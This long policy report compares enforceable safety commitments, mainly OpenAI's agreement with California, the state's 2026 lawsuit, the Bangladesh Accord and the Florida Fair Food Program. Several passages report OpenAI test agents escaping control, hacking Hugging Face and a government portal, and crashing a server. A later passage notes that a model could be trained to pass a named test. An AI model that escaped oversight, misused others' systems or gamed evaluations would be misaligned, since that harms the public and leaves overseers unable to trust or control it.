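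Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, whereas Microsoft can leave the school AI standard on 60 days' notice. Bonta promised not to object on the condition that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and left out no material facts. If OpenAI did not meet that condition, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him, though a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put billions of dollars into the new company.

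Probably only the state can enforce the memorandum. Bonta signed it on behalf of the people of California, so the public is clearly meant to benefit. But a member of the public who sued as a third-party beneficiary would have to show that the suit was consistent with the parties' reasonable expectations. OpenAI and Bonta presumably expected the attorney general to enforce it, since supervising charities is his job.

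If the safety committee demanded a delay and the company released the model anyway, the nonprofit could itself enforce its contract with the company or remove the company's directors. But most of the people deciding whether to do so would also be directors of the company. If they did nothing, Bonta could step in, provided he found out what had happened.

People outside the California attorney general's office can only complain to it. In May 2026, a group called EyesOnOpenAI wrote to the office about OpenAI's dealings with the chip company Cerebras, in which several OpenAI leaders held shares. According to ArcaMax, the group called these ties "evidence of self-dealing" and argued that they triggered the procedures in California's corporations code. The memorandum requires "robust" policies on conflicts of interest, but the group could not make OpenAI show that it had followed them.

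### The record after one year

OpenAI met its clearest deadline with less than two months to spare. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the foundation's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October, accepted that the appointment satisfied the memorandum but called it "the bare minimum". Nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on the company's board.

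The agreement required OpenAI to appoint or reassign someone by late October. The critics suspected that OpenAI appointed Christiano for publicity after the Hugging Face attack, and that motive may have affected the timing. But the agreement did not require the new director to know anything about AI safety, so OpenAI did more than it had to by choosing Christiano.

In September, before the appointment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on each of the 20 concessions as follows.

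| Rating | Number of concessions |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| To be determined | 2 |

The eight presumptions are probably the most informative part of this list. In those cases, the campaign had no evidence of a breach but could not confirm compliance, because OpenAI keeps the relevant contracts and meetings private. For example, the campaign could not tell whether the safety committee's approval right remained in place. Bonta should have received the relevant contract, so he can check this.

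The three ratings of potential noncompliance concern the directors' duty to consider only the mission, the resources the company gives the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's board. For the first rating, the campaign relied mainly on events in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. These events are good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach, because they do not show what the directors knew or whether money influenced them.

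The campaign's evidence on the safety committee's resources is also incomplete, but its concern is reasonable. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff. A committee that depends on the company's employees for information may not learn about a failure until those employees recognise it. On independence, the campaign noted that two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

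In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Not For Private Gain campaign, the new document is weaker because it leaves out the older promise to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities, applies mostly to models in external use, and allows for outside input without requiring it. If OpenAI can be penalised under SB 53 only for breaking the newer framework, its most demanding promises, which are in the older one, are the least likely to be legally enforced.

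The *OpenAI Report Card* criticized OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams. Not For Private Gain still rated OpenAI compliant on its mission because OpenAI had announced no change to it after the restructuring. The memorandum protects only the version of the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation as of October 2025, and it does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team.

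Kolter testified in May, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is some of the best evidence that a promise in the memorandum affected a release, although it comes from the committee's own chair and does not identify the delayed models or the reasons for the delays.

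Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is a fair description of who employs the researchers, but the memorandum also makes the nonprofit responsible for overseeing their work. Taylor's answer gave critics a reason to doubt that OpenAI takes that role seriously. After the attack, OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework and have the safety committee oversee its investigation. It also urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls.

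OpenAI had not published its first annual report on its mission by the time of the September assessment. Not For Private Gain wanted the report to disclose when the committee learned of the security failures and what it did about them. The memorandum requires only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could comply without disclosing either.

### California's suit of November 2026

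Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. Its two claims are for public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, not for breach of the memorandum.

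The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by assuring people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. This part of the suit resembles a deceptive-practices case over a voluntary commitment.

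A public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The nuisance claim could therefore succeed even if OpenAI had made no promises about safety.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted each misleading statement, or each person who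 saw one. Even then, a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI. Any penalty on the foundation would also come out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, which may help OpenAI argue that the problem is hard to solve. But those incidents would not excuse telling the public that the tests were under constant oversight if they were not.

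California and OpenAI also disagree about whether the company cooperated. According to The Vanguard USA, the complaint says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI denied stonewalling and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to an agent that hacked an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

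Bonta had good reasons not to build the case on the memorandum. It contains no promise to keep agents isolated or to monitor them during tests. To prove that directors had considered something other than the mission, he would need evidence of their deliberations, which he may not have. States that never negotiated with OpenAI can also use general laws similar to those he chose. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June on grounds including deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026).

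The memorandum did not prevent the suit either. It leaves both sides' rights in other litigation intact, and Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". He could still bring a claim for breach. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the current case might produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. Those documents might show whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. Myrow cautioned that a settlement before trial could keep much of this from the public.

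### A state compared with a customer or a union

California obtained promises about safety decisions across the whole of OpenAI. A customer could hardly have bargained for that, because OpenAI can do without one customer but could not easily restructure over the objections of two states. A school district that signs a contract with an AI company, for example, can protect its own pupils' data but has little say in how the company tests its next model.

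The state also has less trouble with proof of loss than the National Academy for AI Instruction would have under the school AI standard, because California can seek penalties and a court order without having lost money. Bonta can also issue subpoenas, which the Academy cannot, although he says OpenAI gave him little in response.

But California has its own interest in OpenAI's growth. The memorandum praises OpenAI for the jobs it creates, and the company's first promise in it is to keep its headquarters in the state. When Bonta announced the deal, he listed that commitment beside the ones on safety and charitable assets. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI companies had attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money had helped turn a budget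 deficit into a surplus. The teachers' union has a similar conflict, since the companies fund its Academy. Bonta sued OpenAI despite the state's interest in its growth, but a later attorney general may be less willing to act.

If that happened, nobody else could easily take over. The public depends on a single office to enforce California's memorandum, although Delaware has its own commitments from OpenAI. Under the school AI standard, by contrast, every district that has adopted the terms can sue on its own.

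California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had the most bargaining power before it agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. It may regain some if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which the company reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. If the listing would change who controls the company or materially reduce the nonprofit's rights, OpenAI must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to it.

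## Two older binding agreements outside AI: Bangladeshi factories and Florida tomato farms

OpenAI's agreement with California is a year old and the school AI standard is three months old, so neither shows how a binding agreement holds up over time. Two agreements from other industries have lasted more than a decade. After a factory collapse in 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, which lets the unions take a brand to arbitration over unsafe factories. In Florida, restaurant chains and supermarkets signed contracts with a farmworkers' organisation, the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, about conditions on the farms that grow their tomatoes. The companies that signed were buyers who did not own the dangerous buildings or employ the farmworkers, but they could threaten to stop buying.

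### What the Accord required

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building on the outskirts of Dhaka that housed garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, according to Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman. Within a month about 40 brands had signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 the Accord had 220 brands, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

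The unions insisted on a contract because they had seen voluntary inspections fail. Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019) reports that more than 200 Bangladeshi garment workers died in fires and building collapses in 2005 and 2006. Labour groups asked the brands for stronger inspections then and again in 2010 and 2011, but each time the brands kept their own programmes. The consortium, a factory monitoring group backed by universities, was an observer on the Accord's steering committee, so it is not a neutral source on the Accord or the rival Alliance.

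The Accord gave the unions and the companies three seats each on that committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time. The inspector had two weeks to send a report on each factory to its managers, its workers' representatives and the brands. Within six weeks of the inspection, the public could read the report and the factory's repair plan.

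A brand then had to require its supplier to make the repairs by fixed deadlines. If the supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. If repairs closed a factory, brands had to make the supplier keep paying its workers for up to six months. In March 2014 the Accord's engineers found that the building housing the Softex factory was in danger of collapse, and the workers left. Twelve days later they received the wages they were owed and three months' extra pay. The owner had been ambiguous about paying, and the Worker Rights Consortium credits the Accord's intervention for the payment.

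People still disagree about whether the Accord made brands pay for repairs. The consortium and other labour groups wrote in *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart Gap Plan a Sham* that brands "must pay what it takes to make all factories safe". The Accord's text is a little weaker. It required brands to negotiate terms with their main suppliers that made the repairs "financially feasible", whether through better prices, loans, joint investments, outside donors or direct payment. A factory owner with enough money could therefore end up paying for all the repairs, but if the owner could not afford them, the brand had a contractual duty to find a way to fund them.

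A dispute went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country. The arbitration clause had been drafted in a hurry. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013) pointed out that it named no governing law, no legal seat for the arbitration and no proper set of rules, so a union facing a brand that refused to arbitrate would not know which court to ask for help.

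### Why Gap and Walmart declined

Gap had nearly signed an earlier version of the Accord in 2012 before starting its own voluntary programme. In May 2013 it said it was "six sentences away" from signing, according to Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013). Reuters' *Gap looks for changes to how disputes resolved in courts* reported that Gap would join "today" if the other parties changed how the agreement resolved disputes.

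Gap's chief executive, Glenn Murphy, told shareholders to worry about a document with "unlimited legal liability and risk". His remarks appear in FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers’ Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*, a trade association's copy of a New York Times article. A Gap spokesman added that the text did not specify how factories and buyers would split the cost of repairs, or how several brands using the same factory would share it. Walmart objected that the Accord imposed rules on matters "appropriately left to retailers, suppliers and government". The company promised to inspect all 279 of its Bangladeshi factories within six months.

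European signatories were much less worried about the legal risk. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothing, said a binding agreement "was not a big issue". The legal director of Primark's parent company admitted the document was imperfect and said the signatories would work out the details over the next 45 days. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, agreed that American companies face more lawsuits, since US courts allow class actions and let lawyers work for a share of the winnings. But he noted that a recent Supreme Court decision had made it much harder for foreign workers to sue in the United States over events abroad.

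Gap had a reasonable objection to the Accord's wording, which capped each company's share of the running costs at $500,000 a year but set no limit on what a company might owe for repairs. Some experts estimated that repairs would average $500,000 or more per factory. Gap could have joined and negotiated a formula for sharing these costs, as Primark planned to do, but it would have had to sign before knowing the result.

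### How binding the Alliance was

In July 2013, 17 North American companies, including Gap and Walmart, launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, according to AJOT's *North American group sets Bangladesh factory safety plan* (2013). The Alliance called its agreement legally binding, but the Worker Rights Consortium called it "a non-binding, voluntary initiative" in all relevant respects. The Alliance's *Members Agreement* shows that both descriptions are incomplete.

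| | Accord (2013) | Alliance (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions | Companies only |
| Who chooses the inspectors | An independent safety inspector | Each company, from a list that the Alliance's experts approved |
| Money for repairs | Brands must make repairs affordable for their main suppliers | Loans from companies that choose to offer them |
| Unsafe factories | Brands must drop a supplier that refuses to take part | Each company decides which factories are unsafe |
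| Highest yearly fee | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Leaving early | No exit clause | A fee, unless the company stops buying from Bangladesh |
| Who can enforce the safety terms | Unions and brands, through arbitration | Other members, through the Alliance's bylaws |

Alliance members did have financial obligations. A company that bought more than $250 million of Bangladeshi clothing a year owed $5 million over five years, and it paid the first $2 million at the start. If it quit after a year, it would still owe the other $3 million. These fees were higher than the Accord's, so the Alliance's founders were not simply avoiding the cost of an inspection programme.

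The Alliance's safety terms were much harder to enforce than its fee terms. The agreement gave no rights to third parties, and the members waived all legal claims against each other. According to the Worker Rights Consortium, the only penalty under the bylaws was expulsion and the loss of fees already paid. If Walmart kept buying from a factory with locked exits, a worker there could not enforce the agreement, and Gap could at most ask the Alliance to expel Walmart. This report therefore treats the safety terms as a voluntary commitment, even though the fee terms were binding.

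The Alliance still had some of the provisions an effective programme needs, although the consortium wrote that it had none. Members had to have every factory inspected within a year, and the Alliance had to publish a monthly list of factories with the problems inspectors found. In April 2014 it also gave workers a right to refuse dangerous work, which the Accord had included from the start. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) limited this right to imminent and serious danger to the worker's life, so a worker who noticed slowly widening cracks in a wall might not qualify.

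### Repairs under both agreements

The Alliance reported a higher repair rate than the Accord. By the end of its five-year term, its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs, including 90 per cent of those most important for saving lives, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018). The article also reported that 428 factories had finished their original repair plans. The Accord's rate was 84 per cent in April 2018, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*. Just Style's *Bangladesh Accord admits major safety concerns remain* reported that in October 2017 only 120 of the Accord's 1,699 factories had finished every repair from their first inspection.

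The two rates are hard to compare. Each programme calculated its own, and the Alliance's figures are from several months later. The Alliance also removed 178 factories from its list for making too little progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). If nine factories have each made 95 per cent of their repairs and a tenth factory has made 20 per cent, dropping the tenth raises the average from 87.5 to 95 per cent without any further repairs. The Accord dropped factories too, but it had removed only 96 from a much larger group by the time of Anner's *Binding Power* (2018).

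Verification also makes a difference. Anner counted 131,953 safety violations in 1,621 Accord factories, and inspectors had confirmed that 97,235 of those violations were fixed. That is about 74 per cent, ten percentage points below the rate campaigners were quoting the same year, perhaps because the higher figure included repairs that inspectors had not yet checked.

Anner argued that the Accord's legal force, and the power it gave workers' representatives, had compelled brands to change how they bought clothes. The Alliance's results complicate this argument, because its members reported many repairs without giving workers any power to enforce them. Alliance members had made large public promises after Rana Plaza, and journalists and unions were comparing them with the Accord every few months. A weak agreement may perform better when a strong one exists alongside it, but the repair rates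 are not enough to show whether this is true.

The stronger evidence for the Accord is how long it lasted. The Alliance closed in December 2018, and its members hired a local company to monitor their factories. The Accord's brands and unions signed new agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The 2023 agreement runs for three years and renews automatically for another three. By 30 September 2026 it covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord.

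In 2020 a Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Factory owners have been difficult partners. They had not signed the Accord, although they had to do most of the work. Their trade association said the 2021 agreement could not apply to Bangladeshi factories and that the council would not follow it, according to The Daily Star's *Not much done since Accord left*. The article also reported that 1,039 factories were not yet fully safe.

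The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 hazards at Accord factories up to 30 June 2026, 81 per cent of which inspectors had confirmed as fixed. The council changed its method in January 2026, so the 81 per cent figure is not evidence that progress has slipped since 2018. Inspectors first found nearly two-fifths of the hazards in follow-up inspections, which suggests that one good inspection does not keep a factory safe for long.

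Factories reported that they had fixed 73 per cent of the faults in their boilers, but inspectors had confirmed only 13 per cent. Most of this gap is probably a backlog, because regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025. Until inspectors catch up, workers have to rely on the factories' own reports for the unconfirmed repairs.

### The arbitration cases against two brands

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands whose names remain secret. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers meet repair deadlines nor negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. Redacted passages in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) show that the steering committee did not reach a decision on the merits of either case. In one case, the three union members found that the complaint had merit and the three brand members found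 that it did not.

The brands then argued that the unions could not go to arbitration, because the Accord allowed an appeal only from a decision and the committee had not made one. That reading would have let the brands' representatives block any case by voting together. The tribunal rejected the argument in September 2017. It found that the committee had investigated each complaint and recorded an outcome, and that the Accord did not require a detailed judgment.

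The gaps in the arbitration clause caused less trouble than they could have because both brands, despite complaining of "deficiencies" in the clause, agreed to use a standard set of international rules for these disputes only. A less cooperative brand might have spent years arguing about which court had jurisdiction. The 2018 Accord fixed part of the problem by naming The Hague as the seat and the Permanent Court of Arbitration as the administrator (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018).

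The brands settled in December 2017 and January 2018, before a hearing planned for March, so the tribunal never ruled on whether they had broken the agreement. According to IndustriALL, the second brand to settle agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting the unions' work with suppliers' employees. IndustriALL (2018) later confirmed that both brands had met their terms.

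The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, whereas experts had estimated that repairs would cost $500,000 for an average factory. The factories may already have done much of the work, and other brands may have shared the cost. Still, the sum is far from the unlimited liability Gap feared. The cases took two years from the first filing to the formal end. That is a dangerously long wait for a factory with a missing fire door, and the repair deadline had passed before the case began.

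### The Fair Food Program

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers began by campaigning against restaurant chains, because tomato growers would not negotiate with it. Taco Bell's owner, Yum Brands, signed first, in 2005, after a four-year boycott. McDonald's followed in 2007, and Burger King, Whole Foods and Subway in 2008. The large catering companies joined over the next two years, then Trader Joe's and Chipotle in 2012 and Walmart in January 2014.

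Each buyer agreed to pay a small premium, originally a penny per pound of tomatoes, which growers add to pickers' pay. At first, little of the money reached the pickers. The growers' trade association had threatened to fine members that took part, and some of the premium was held in escrow. The association reversed its position in November 2010, and most of Florida's tomato industry was taking part by the following season. As in Bangladesh, the agreements had little effect until the buyers' suppliers cooperated.

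Participating growers must follow a code of conduct that bans forced labour, child labour and sexual assault, and covers everyday matters such as shade, water and recording hours correctly. A separate nonprofit, the Fair Food Standards Council, exists only to monitor the programme. Its auditors read payroll records and interview a large share of the workers on each farm. Workers can also call a complaint line at any hour, and the council's investigators answer it. The code forbids growers from punishing anyone for calling.

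Suppose a crew leader threatens a picker who asks for her unpaid wages. She can call the complaint line without hiring a lawyer. An investigator interviews the crew, and the council gives the grower a plan to correct the problem, which might include back pay and dismissing the crew leader. If the grower refuses, the council suspends it, and every participating buyer must stop purchasing its tomatoes until it complies. A grower might ignore a fine, but it would find losing McDonald's, Walmart and Subway at once much harder to ignore.

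Wendy's is the best-known holdout. It argued that it should not have to pay another company's workers, and that its own code of conduct for suppliers already covered how workers were treated. It also stopped buying Florida tomatoes and later moved its purchases to greenhouses, so it said the programme had little relevance to its supply chain. The coalition replied that workers can suffer abuse in greenhouses too, and that they cannot enforce a company's own code. Wendy's was free to buy its tomatoes elsewhere, and once it did, it no longer needed Florida's programme, but this left open who protected the workers in the greenhouses.

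Walmart's decision is harder to explain, because it accepted in Florida much of what it had rejected in Bangladesh eight months earlier. The most likely reason is cost. Walmart could easily budget for a premium per pound, whereas nobody in 2013 could tell it what it might owe for factory repairs. The Florida programme had also been running for a few seasons when Walmart joined, so the company could see how it worked.

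The programme reports that buyers have paid tens of millions of dollars in premiums and that its investigators have resolved thousands of complaints. The premiums directly benefit workers, but the number of complaints is harder to interpret, because a large number could mean that farms are badly run or that workers trust the complaint line enough to use it. Neither total is compared with figures from similar farms outside the programme, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the contracts caused.

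### What an AI contract could copy

The remedy the unions sought in the Bangladesh cases would be useful in an AI contract. The unions had lost no money themselves, and asked the tribunal to make the brands put the cost of repairs in escrow. The National Academy for AI Instruction would have to prove its own loss to win damages from Microsoft. Its contract could instead require a company that trained on pupils' essays to pay for removing them and retraining the model, or to pay a fixed amount to the affected districts.

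School districts could also borrow the Florida rule on purchasing. The Academy can expel a company from the standard, but districts may still buy from it. If a few hundred districts agreed in advance not to renew contracts with an expelled company, it would lose sales as well as publicity. The districts would need advice on competition law first. Switching suppliers would also be much harder for them than for the tomato buyers, who could find another grower within days. A district that has put its lessons, email and documents on Google's software may need a year or more to leave.

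Garment workers can see a crack in the wall, and pickers know when their pay is short, but pupils and teachers cannot see whether an AI company has trained on their work. The company's engineers can, so an AI complaint line would have to accept calls from employees and protect them from dismissal. That is close to the opposite of OpenAI's rule that unapproved employees must involve the company before they talk to Apollo.

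The inspections are the hardest part to copy in AI. An engineer can check a factory's wiring against an established safety code, but there are few agreed tests of a model's behaviour. If a company promises that its chatbot will not encourage self-harm, one evaluator might try a hundred short questions and find nothing, while another holds a single three-hour conversation and gets a dangerous reply. An arbitrator would struggle to decide whether the company had broken its promise.

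Some AI promises can be checked in much the same way as a factory's wiring. An auditor with access to the records can check whether a training set contains school essays or whether a company deleted data on time. Contracts could start with these promises, setting a deadline and requiring published results for each one, as the Accord did for each factory. For a promise about behaviour, the contract could name the test, the version of the model and the passing score. That would give an arbitrator a definite standard to apply, although a company could then train its model to pass the named test without making it much safer.

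## When one company's standard becomes the industry's, and why large providers stay out

If a district adopts the school AI standard with Microsoft, the standard does not protect the district when its pupils use Google's software. The standard can protect most American pupils only if it spreads to the other large providers, as the tomato agreements spread from Taco Bell's owner to Walmart. Whether a provider joins depends mostly on what it would lose by staying out, and a provider whose customers cannot easily leave may lose very little.

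### How a standard spreads

Buyers can demand that other vendors match one company's standard. A district shopping for a reading app can ask for Microsoft's training ban, and a small vendor that needs the sale will find it hard to refuse. Privacy experts quoted by Education Week thought the standard could shape conversations with AI providers even at schools that aren't Microsoft customers. Later buyers can also reuse the wording, as districts already do with the general offer in the model privacy contract.

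A union can use its deal with one employer as the model for deals with others, a practice known as pattern bargaining. In autumn 2023 the United Auto Workers was on strike at Ford, Stellantis and General Motors. It reached a deal with Ford on 25 October that included a general wage increase of 25 per cent over a contract running to 2028. Stellantis agreed to the same general increase three days later, and General Motors on 30 October. Toyota, Honda and Hyundai then raised pay at their American factories, which the union did not represent, probably in part to discourage workers from joining it.

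The AFT is trying something similar, and Anthropic's contract copies much of Microsoft's. But the car workers could stop production at General Motors if it refused Ford's terms. The AFT cannot stop work at Google, so it depends on teachers and districts to pressure the company.

Insurers and investors can also require companies to meet a standard before they provide coverage or funding. In the early 2020s, many cyber insurers began asking whether companies required a second proof of identity at login, and some refused to cover those that did not. An insurer could ask an AI company for its audit reports before covering claims over pupils' data. Because its own money would be at risk, the insurer might read the reports more carefully than a busy school district would.

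Finally, legislators can write the standard into law, as many states did with the principles of the Student Privacy Pledge. This is the only route that applies to providers that do not want to join.

### A simple joining condition

Suppose that meeting a standard costs a provider *C* dollars a year in audits, engineering and legal work. If the provider stays out, it loses only the buyers who ask for the standard and then leave because they didn't get it. It therefore pays to join when

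*sLmR* ≥ *C*

where *R* is the provider's yearly revenue, *s* is the share of that revenue from buyers who ask for the standard, *L* is the share of those buyers who would really leave, and *m* is the profit margin.

In this invented example, a standard costs $9 million a year, and two providers each keep 30 cents of profit from every dollar of revenue. The smaller provider has revenue of $200 million. If buyers who account for 30 per cent of that revenue ask for the standard, and half of them would leave without it, the provider stands to lose $30 million in sales and $9 million in profit, so it joins.

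The dominant provider has revenue of $1 billion. Only 5 per cent of the buyers who ask it to join would leave if it refused, because their lessons, email and documents are all in its software, so it joins only when buyers with 60 per cent of its revenue ask. If half of those who ask would leave, it would join when buyers with 6 per cent of its revenue asked. The provider's size does not explain its reluctance, because higher revenue makes joining more worthwhile if the cost stays the same.

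*L* is fixed in the condition, but it probably rises as competitors sign, because a district that wants the standard then has more providers to choose from. If *L* for the dominant provider rose from 5 to 10 per cent, the share of revenue needed to persuade it would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. Microsoft's and Anthropic's signatures may therefore put some pressure on Google, though only at schools that could manage without Google's other tools.

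The condition also leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Liability.** A binding agreement can lead to damages as well as yearly costs. If expected damages raised *C* to $15 million, the dominant provider in the example would join only if every buyer asked.
- **New customers and goodwill.** A provider may gain sales by signing, or please a regulator.
- **Precedent.** A company that accepts a training ban for schools may expect hospitals to ask for one next.
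- **Free products.** A provider loses no revenue when a teacher stops using a free chatbot, although it may lose a future customer.
- **Existing practice.** If a company already follows the rules, *C* is close to zero, and even weak pressure may be enough.

The last of these fits Google's decision to sign the Student Privacy Pledge in January 2015, since the company said it had already made the same commitments.

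### A game model of safety commitments

The joining condition covers one provider at a time, but when developers race to build a more capable model, each one's best choice also depends on what its rivals do. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when members of a population tend to copy whoever is doing well.

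Later work built on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which a developer either follows safety precautions at every step or ignores them completely. Following the precautions costs more and takes longer. The developer that finishes first wins a large prize, and two that finish together split it. A winner that ignored the precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

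In the paper's main example, an unsafe developer works one and a half times as fast as a safe one. The race lasts about 100 rounds at the safe speed, and the prize is worth 100 units for each of those rounds. Leaving aside small running costs and earnings, two safe developers each make 50 per round. Two unsafe developers would each make 75 because they finish sooner, but a 60 per cent chance of disaster reduces this to 30. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, or 60 after the same reduction. Both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each can gain by being unsafe.

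At this speed, private and joint interests conflict when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, safe behaviour spreads without any agreement. Below it, the two developers do better if both take the risk.

Han and colleagues then allowed pairs of developers to promise each other that they would work safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one developer breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution such as the EU punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that punishes the other also slows down a little itself. A developer that never promised can cut corners without punishment.

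When risk was in the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to promise, punish a partner that cheated, and cut corners against anyone who refused to promise. At higher risks, the most common strategy was to work safely without promising. At low risks, developers that openly declined to promise did best. Han and colleagues count this as a benefit, because punishing all unsafe work would have suppressed useful innovation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews this line of research, draws the same contrast between punishing all unsafe work and punishing only broken promises.

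The commitments worked best when punishing a developer for breaking its promise slowed that developer a lot and the punisher only a little. When punishment slowed both equally, some developers made the promise and broke it. Punishment by an institution gave similar results, but a penalty half as large prevented less unsafe work in the conflict range.

Deceptive-practices law resembles the institution in this model because it punishes a company that breaks a public promise but not one that never made a promise. Anthropic's revised safety policy makes a pause depend partly on competitors, which is somewhat like the model's most successful strategy, where developers refuse to be the only ones acting safely.

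The model assumes that cheating will be discovered, but outsiders cannot count on discovering it at AI companies. For example, an agent can escape from a test without the developer's rivals hearing about it. Better evaluators would make real commitments more like those in the model.

A more serious limitation is that, in the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings without harming the public. When Han and colleagues describe risky work as collectively preferred, they mean preferred by the developers as a group. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, society might want precautions even when the risk was well below 33 per cent. The argument against punishing developers that decline to promise would then be much weaker.

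The commitment model also has only two developers in each race. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results in larger races, but they left commitments among more than two developers for later work. Six companies could find it much harder than two to agree on who had cheated.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides evidence on what happens when nobody punishes a broken commitment. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the American industry's reputation. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989. Members had to adopt the programme's principles and its codes of practice for areas such as pollution and emergency planning, but the association had no explicit sanctions for members that fell short.

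*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

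King and Lenox's explanation is that poor performers could enjoy the programme's reputation without doing the work. If the public cannot tell members apart, a polluter benefits from the other members' good behaviour. Some developers in Han and colleagues' model similarly promise to be safe and then cheat.

The study does not prove that joining made companies worse, because they chose whether to join. A company that expected trouble reducing its emissions may have joined for protection. The companies also reported their own emissions, and the figures are weak evidence about the programme's other goals, such as preventing accidents. Still, they don't support the idea that membership alone improves conduct. In the following decade the association began requiring outside certification, which suggests it also saw a need for stronger checks.

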